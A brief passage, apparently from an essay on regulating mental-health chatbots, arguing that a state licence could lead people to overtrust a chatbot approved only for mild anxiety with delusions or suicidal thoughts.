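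A licence could also mislead people about what a model can do. Someone who learns that a chatbot is licensed may trust it to help with delusions or suicidal thoughts, even if the state approved it only for mild anxiety.
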